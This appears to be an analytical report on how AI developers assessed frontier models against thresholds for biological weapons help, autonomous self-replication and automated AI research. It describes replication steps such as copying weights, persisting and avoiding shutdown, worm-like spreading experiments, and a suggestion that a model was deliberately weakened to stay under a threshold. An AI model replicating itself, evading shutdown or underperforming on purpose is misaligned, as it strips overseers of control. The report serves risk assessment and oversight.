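| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package their contents | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | Share of variation explained (1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which pairings of viral protein and animal receptor allow entry into cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
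| Which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA | Average surprise at the real mutations (lower is better) | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The last two scores come from a version of Astra without the usual refusals. It did slightly better than the ordinary version, but worse on the protein test.

Astra missed every threshold, but not by comparable amounts. The fourth score is logarithmic, so its gap is larger than it looks. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, a model at the threshold would have given the real mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

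Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than measuring its distance from the thresholds. Sol scored 0.529 on the viral-shell test, 0.30 on the protein test and 0.43 on the cell-entry test. Astra clearly improved on only the protein test, a much smaller advance than it made in cyber. This suggests that biology's later arrival at the second level partly reflects the models' capabilities.

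OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. It set the viral shell threshold with guidance from internal and outside experts. For the other three, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the mutation test it also used a simple statistical forecast based on mutations in other experimental runs. Unlike the High thresholds, none of the four is based on human experts' scores. Nobody has measured how accurate such predictions must be before they help someone make a new weapon, so we can't tell how close Astra is to being dangerous from the fact that its score of 0.528 is close to the 0.600 threshold.

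OpenAI also reported results from two older tests for the last time. In one, the model had to pick which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell models that exactly one of the five was correct, but some interim versions worked it out from the name of a setting in the test software. A model that knew this could score about 20% by guessing, close to the 30% threshold. But Astra scored 0%, compared with Sol's 7.6%.

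The other retired test asked models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins, and compared their designs with those of a free design program. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, far below the 90% threshold. Another predictive model judged the designs, with no laboratory experiment, so a high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. OpenAI had begun work on replacements before it tested Astra, and Astra was also below the old thresholds, so the change did not decide the rating.

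OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable if design is a bottleneck. But an expert can already use specialised software to predict how proteins behave, and might want a general model for planning or for ideas. Astra could score low on prediction and still be useful for either. OpenAI says it is expanding its tests to cover other routes to harm.

### Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and is much like the threshold behind the 2025 flag. Anthropic's finding on CB-1 is still precautionary. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the card later says that it is difficult to be fully confident.

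The wording of CB-2, which covers novel weapons, has changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's spring 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

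Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026. To reach it under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could then use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number (possibly hundreds) of world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. The potential harm must now be at least comparable to COVID-19.

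The revised threshold excludes a model that saves experts a great deal of time without replacing any of them, though such a model might have met the old wording. But the revision also widened the threshold to include weapons about as destructive as COVID-19.

Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. *CB Threat Models* gives this some support, because it had already interpreted the older threshold as requiring the abilities of a world-leading expert or a top research team. But the change of wording is substantial, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two weeks later. The "not crossed" findings for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 therefore refer to somewhat different thresholds.

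### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic found Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic could not cite low scores for Mythos 5.1 on automated tests of biological design.

In one test, models received measurements of RNA sequences, without being told what had been measured, and had to predict the results for other sequences and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people with strong skills in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of this group at prediction and above the 75th at design. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers in the US labour market.

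Anthropic and OpenAI also used tests from Dyno on the shells of a gene-therapy virus. Anthropic counted a result as notable if the model's reasoning alone beat ESM-2, an openly available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. In OpenAI's version ESM-2 scored 0.288, so Astra's 0.528 would have been notable by a similar rule. The scores are not directly comparable, because Astra had thousands of labelled examples to learn from and Mythos 5.1 had none in this part of the test. Still, a result OpenAI counts as below threshold could have been above it if OpenAI had used Anthropic's kind of benchmark.

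Anthropic considers high scores on these tests necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so its conclusion that the model has not reached CB-2 depends mostly on assessments by people who worked with it. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

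Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak questions and gave overoptimistic plans. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers. These faults are directly relevant to CB-2 because spotting them often takes the expertise that the model is supposed to replace. Most reviewers used an earlier version without refusals. Anthropic suspects that the faults were somewhat worse in that version, but it observed similar faults in the released model.

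An exercise on a harmless counterpart of the problem, protecting a crop against an engineered disease, gave a less reassuring result. Five PhD biologists each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is close to the substitution CB-2 describes, though these specialists were not necessarily world-leading, and with only five teams the scores could easily have come out differently.

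For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a larger exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. thezvi quotes the results from the system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

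Feasibility scores were much less impressive, with no report so far above 3 out of 10. Mythos 5.2 was very capable at literature review and computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The exercise thus showed that the model could save a lot of time, but not that it could supply a specialist's judgement. Anthropic's finding fits the current wording of CB-2. The time savings would have counted for more under the older wording, which required only significant help, although the weapons would also have had to be more destructive.

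Mythos 5.2 has also done useful biological design work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model developed a method for predicting the structure of gene-therapy virus shells, and that the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic test packaging success rather than structure, so this result does not show how Mythos 5.2 would score on their tests.

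### What result would count as crossing

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but raises the same objection as he does for cyber: Anthropic has not said what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also worries that a series of modest improvements could hide the point at which someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses.

One possible criterion is a score of 4 on Anthropic's rating scale, which means advice equal to that of a world-leading expert. But Anthropic has not said how many experts would have to give that score, or what it would do if they disagreed as widely as the three chemists did. It also has not set a feasibility score for the team exercises. Without such criteria, outsiders can follow the reasons for each negative finding but can't predict when that finding will change.

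*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but objects to how much it depends on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. The review notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had arranged one for autonomy. It also estimates that human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the resources given to Mythos 5.1, so the model might have done better with more. Since Mythos 5.1 had already passed Anthropic's first benchmark on that test, a higher score would mainly have made the conclusion depend more on the experts' judgement.

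A clearer threshold might change Anthropic's safeguards less than one would expect. Its policy for CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. It already applies broader biological safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than to its weaker models, though it has not found that either crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers should base such decisions on formal warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, defined by how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would give outsiders a record of progress that they cannot get from a series of "not crossed" findings.

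Anthropic's November release still restricts biology. Fable 5.2, the public version of the model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

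## Autonomous replication, 2023 to 2026

Under Anthropic's first framework, early signs of autonomous replication would have put a model at ASL-3. But the ASL-3 flag of May 2025 was for biology, and by November 2026 no developer had flagged a model for replication.

This is partly because models still fail at some of the necessary steps, at least outside simplified tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had also stopped using replication as a threshold by April 2025, so later progress could not trigger a flag.

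### What a model would have to do

To replicate without human help, a model must obtain money or computing power, get a copy of its own weights, run the copy on a new machine, and persist by keeping its access and avoiding shutdown.

The second step is hardest for the strongest models. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that current models would struggle to steal weights because the files are very large and some companies have begun to guard against theft. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that frontier models also need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Small open-weight models don't have these problems, since anyone can download them and run them on modest hardware, but they are worse at everything else.

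Some agents could replicate without copying model weights. OpenClaw, for example, is software that lets a language model act as a long-running agent, and the files that define one such agent total roughly 50 kilobytes. An agent could easily copy those files, but the copy would still need a model to run on, and the provider of a commercial model could cut it off.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

ARC Evals (now METR) tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication abilities in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents by giving language models tools, then tested them on twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest of these tasks.

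The team called this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". It was concerned partly because limiting a system's other abilities may become much harder once the system can replicate and adapt. Withdrawing a dangerous model from the developer's own service would not remove copies that the developer can't find.

GPT-4o did no better at replication the following year, failing all 100 of OpenAI's trials. A low rating for replication was well supported at that point.

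### How replication left the frameworks

Under OpenAI's original framework, a model could get a Medium rating for autonomy on coding skill alone. When OpenAI gave o3-mini that rating in January 2025, it cited better coding and research engineering. The rating is therefore poor evidence that o3-mini was any closer to copying itself than GPT-4o had been.

OpenAI split the autonomy category in April 2025. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category and put replication on its research list, along with long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI accepted that the risks on that list could cause severe harm but said they did not yet meet its five criteria for tracking.

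OpenAI did not say which criterion replication failed to meet. It was most likely measurability, because OpenAI described the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations" and was still developing threat models and advanced tests for the others. That was a fair description of the tests at the time.

Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. It stopped using replication as a trigger for ASL-3 and made autonomy a checkpoint, based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Its autonomy thresholds now concerned AI research. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses a model's abilities together with the protections already in place.

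There is a reasonable case for these changes, because replication is dangerous mainly for what the copies might do, and several of the skills it requires already count towards other thresholds. A model that can break into computers and stay there should raise concern in cyber, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But outsiders can't learn from a cyber rating whether a model could pay for its own computing power or get a working copy of itself running elsewhere.

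### RepliBench and the 60% figure

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, is the best-known replication test and appeared in the same month that OpenAI moved replication to its research list. It divides the problem into acquiring resources, obtaining model weights, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting. Its summary lists 201 tasks and five models, while the longer account from the UK's AI Security Institute lists seven models.

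The models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to install themselves on that hardware and keep access to it. In one of the harder tests, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network, and each copy had to be able to do the same. No model could perform every component of replication, and the institute did not claim that a model that passed all the component tests could replicate from start to finish.

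According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI reported that models' success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

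The 60% is an average over tasks that the UK AI Security Institute labels "simplified", so it is not the chance that a model could replicate. A model that passed each of the four steps 60% of the time, independently, would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it instead always passed three-fifths of the tasks and never passed the rest, it might never complete the process. The weak steps therefore matter more than the average, and they were much the same ones RepliBench had found earlier.

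### Claims that models had already replicated

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, weaker than the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, could copy themselves without human help. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), noted that both companies had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for those flagship models. The Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methodology.

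The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of its ten trials, and Qwen did so in 90% of its ten. In one scenario, the researchers set the model up to copy itself when it was about to be shut down. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. The models sometimes dealt with unexpected problems, such as missing files or conflicting software, without help.

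The most common objection was that the models had followed orders. This matters for the claim that AI is trying to escape, which the experiment did not show, but much less for claims about ability, since a malicious person could give the same order.

The objection about difficulty is stronger. The team gave the models suitable tools and a computing environment, so the models did not have to earn money, break into anything or stay hidden. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and a copy's survival is not evidence that it can persist if nobody tries to remove it. The scores also seem odd, because GPT-4o scored zero in 100 trials and neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 was clearly a stronger model. Differences in the tasks and supporting software probably explain most of the gap. The experiment did show that a model from 2024 could set up a working copy of itself under favourable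 conditions.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a later study, from May 2026, in which models also broke into other machines, transferred their own files and started copies that could continue the attack. The researchers called it the first demonstration of a model doing all this end to end. They too had told the models to replicate, and the target machines were deliberately full of security flaws.

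That is close to the worm-writing task in Anthropic's 2023 draft test. The test had five tasks, so the May study can't show that a model would have met the whole threshold. But if Anthropic had kept its original rule, it might well have had to consider a replication flag by 2026.

### Anthropic's experiments with small models

Anthropic returned to the subject on 12 October 2026 with *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). A few weeks earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The paper studied how small models might begin to do something like this with cheap household devices.

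They ran three main experiments, none of which involved a small model copying itself from start to finish.

| What they tested | Model | Result | What the test left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a model running on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | Worked on 8 of 9 types | Spreading to other machines |
| Running a model on cheap devices | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each | A useful speed |
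| Spreading through a simulated network | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | Reached all 8 machines in four trials and 7 in a fifth | Security on the target machines, and copying GLM-5.2 itself |

The television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or very roughly a thousand words an hour. A model can therefore run on cheap hardware, but it would work extremely slowly.

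The network experiment came closest to replication. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the process unaided. It was far too large to run on the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each device. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* concludes that Anthropic had not shown a small model independently copying itself across consumer devices.

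Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better at setting up a copy when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is a limited form of adaptation, since only the notes changed, not the models' weights.

Zhou and Freeman treated the network result as an upper bound on real-world success because the simulated devices did not require a login. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

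### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic's warning that small models might be months away from replicating depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman. They estimated that a model with at most 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

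The trend was measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on that index and still be worse at long sequences of practical steps, where small models currently fail. GLM-5.2 also succeeded against undefended machines, so matching it would not show that a small model could succeed against defended ones.

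Slow replication is a further obstacle. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the television boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. Conventional malware can do its work in seconds. Anthropic also estimated that a hypothetical network of about two million hijacked devices would have the combined output of roughly 40 high-end Nvidia chips from an earlier generation. A replicator could target more powerful hardware, but such hardware is often better defended.

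The forecast is therefore a reasonable estimate of when small models might pass Anthropic's simplified test, but a much weaker guide to when one might spread in the wild. Anthropic said only that small replicators "may be possible soon after" the models reach that level.

### The reply from security experts

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the post showed signs of "vendor exaggeration". He told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). That seems right about the danger in October 2026, but it doesn't rebut the forecast, which was about models that did not exist yet.

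Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines were left open. He wrote that the test was "engineered to succeed" and had still failed to show what its headline claimed.

Kurtzer's point about open machines is the most important of these, because gaining and keeping access are among the steps the UK institute found hardest. Still, many real devices are badly protected. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, built from devices such as routers and internet-connected cameras, helped knock Amazon, PayPal and other major services offline for many users. Anthropic's simulation was easier than the real world, but for the worst-protected devices the difference may be smaller than Kurtzer implied.

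Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech and co-wrote a study of Mirai, expects self-replicating models to arrive eventually. But he told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that "self-replicating" was a misleading name for Anthropic's experiments. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small coordinating program on each device than a whole model. He expects AI mainly to take over the work of adapting malware to new devices, which people now do. That would change the economics of attacks without creating a new kind of attack.

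Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, was closer to Anthropic. He would have predicted summer 2027 as the time to start really worrying, only a few months later than Anthropic's forecast. The dispute is therefore more about how much harm small models could do with these skills than about whether they will gain them.

Even if a small model starts to replicate, developers' frameworks may not flag it. They focus on each company's newest and most capable models, while this threat comes from much weaker ones that anyone can already download. Stronger safeguards, the usual response to a flag, would not help much either. Canal says nobody has a robust way to stop users from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Anthropic instead proposes measures for devices and networks, such as banning easily guessed default passwords and having internet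 providers restrict infected customers' access until they fix the problem.

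## Automated AI research, 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept a threshold for automated AI research when they stopped using one for replication. The worry is a feedback loop in which a model that speeds up research helps its developer build the next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. Each round leaves less time to test a model before staff use it to build another. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models would develop their own successors without human help.

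By the time Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026, the threshold had come to include how fast the whole company was improving its models, as well as what a single model could do.

### The older threshold

Until 2026, Anthropic's first AI research threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic tested its models on sample research tasks, and if they did badly, it could rule out that they had reached the threshold. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models were doing well enough that the tests were close to saturation, so it relied more on the opinions of staff who used the model heavily.

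Those users estimated that Opus 4.5 made them about twice as productive at the median, and more than three times on average. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. wunan didn't believe the estimates, because METR had found in an earlier study that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Both objections are sound, because if staff can't judge how much faster they work, their answers can neither establish an acceleration nor rule one out.

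Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. None of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 posed a low risk of automating research, but METR thought the published case did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026).

The older policy had a second, higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model would reach it if Anthropic observed or projected two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It estimated that effective compute had grown roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold meant growth of about 1,000-fold in a year.

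In 2026 Anthropic dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, the one it was finding hardest to rule out. It adapted the idea of compressing two years of AI progress into one.

### The current rule

Zinner explains that Anthropic can now meet its threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is a much higher bar than replacing one junior employee, and Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2 is close to it.

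The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Two further conditions apply:

- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
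- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic notes that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In an invented example, a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 working and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, the project takes 75 days, so research moves 1.33 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would still take 50 days.

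Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. Suppose that research and extra computing power each contribute half of normal progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Research that moves 1.33 times as fast then raises overall progress by only 17%:

0.5 × 1.33 + 0.5 ≈ 1.17.

To double overall progress, research would have to move three times as fast. Speeding up the researchers would not be enough in this example, because experiments take up half the time. AI would also have to speed up the experiments or help staff choose better ones.

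The real shares are unknown and probably change as AI takes over more of the work. But in any realistic case, doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

### Measuring the pace

Anthropic tracks its progress with an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the AECI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic includes some private benchmarks, so outsiders can reproduce the method but not the exact scores.

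A five-point gain roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a task, though this can only hold for tasks it usually fails. Claude Mythos Preview scored 158.3 in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, but R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* notes that Anthropic calculated this from a subset of only 11 results. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, slightly above Fable 5's 161. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* points out that it was the first Opus model on the steeper trend that Mythos Preview had begun.

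When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic interviewed the people behind its advances and concluded that the gains were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This could well have been true of Mythos Preview but not of its successors, because any help the model gave Anthropic's researchers would show up only in the scores of models released months later.

The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection after converting the scores to Epoch's public index. He found that Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's own trend but not above the industry's. Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. A company that is catching up may speed up for a while without help from AI, so his finding bears on the cause of any speedup. It doesn't affect whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, because Anthropic's rule compares the company with its own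 past.

Anthropic published a new risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

Anthropic wrote in the report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording did not show how close this was to 2. METR's view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July was tentative, since most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned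 towards thinking it had not.

The index may also miss gains that matter for research. One internal model, which Anthropic shared with METR under the codename Model 2, scored only about 1.5 points higher on it than Mythos 5. Yet on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 did far better than Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 broad general skills because it was only for internal use.

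### METR's assessment

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR had scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length.

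METR compared how steeply Anthropic's index scores had risen before and after October 2025. The later rise was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Almost every version still showed a pace of about twice the old one, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

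The trend would have looked slower from released models alone. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The newest, Model 4, finished training between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

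METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the interval. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so its account is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people, not models, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

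There is little public evidence about the cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made important contributions alone. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research would move only 1.85 times as fast in the example of the 100-day project, because researchers working 12 times as fast would still need about 54 days.

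Anthropic also measures how much of its research work Claude does, rating each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, a model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders can't convert this large increase into a rate of progress without knowing how much the tasks matter or how long people would have taken to do them.

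METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

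### A change of slope or a one-off jump

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index supports a smaller speed-up. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. To see how this affects the estimate, write a model's expected score after October 2025 as

score = *a* + *bt* + *J* + *c*(*t* − *t*₀).

Here *t* is the date, *t*₀ is October 2025, *a* sets the starting level, *b* is the old annual gain, *J* is a one-off jump and *c* is the lasting increase in the annual gain. The speed-up is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. If *J* is zero, all of the improvement above the old trend comes from *c*. If part of that improvement was a jump, *c* is smaller, and Ord's version gives a speed-up of about 1.4.

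A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart with only a year of scores after the change. Later models help, because after a one-time jump scores go back to rising at the old rate. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that a change of slope now fitted its scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported. This is evidence against a jump alone, but not necessarily against a mixture of the two such as Ord's.

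Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted. This plausibly explains how METR could be right, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

METR said its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could also be too low. For example, AI's mathematics scores have not begun to rise much faster, even though models have begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

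The assessment still changed some experts' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

### Not met on 9 November, met on 10 November

| Date | Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 (1.97 by METR's calculation) |
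| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic concluded that using the model internally had not doubled the pace of its overall research progress. But the evidence was close, as 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more, thezvi reports.

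Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

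The two November findings are consistent because Anthropic assessed the effect of one existing model in the card and the direction of its research in the filing. The rule allows the second kind of assessment because it counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one. Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark score reflects research that staff finished months earlier, often with the help of older models, so a developer that waits for its scores to show a doubling will act late.

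thezvi accepts that future models will meet the threshold but thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as well. With a point estimate of 1.88 and about a third of the refits at 2 or above, Anthropic could not confidently claim that the acceleration was below 2. METR had also tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay under the line, but this is speculation. A company can have other reasons for releasing a version that is weaker at research.

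Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' report and the company's policy. She did not present this as METR's official position.

The criticism is strongest if Anthropic should treat AI research as it treated biology in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. By that standard, an interval reaching 2.28 would have been enough to justify precautions.

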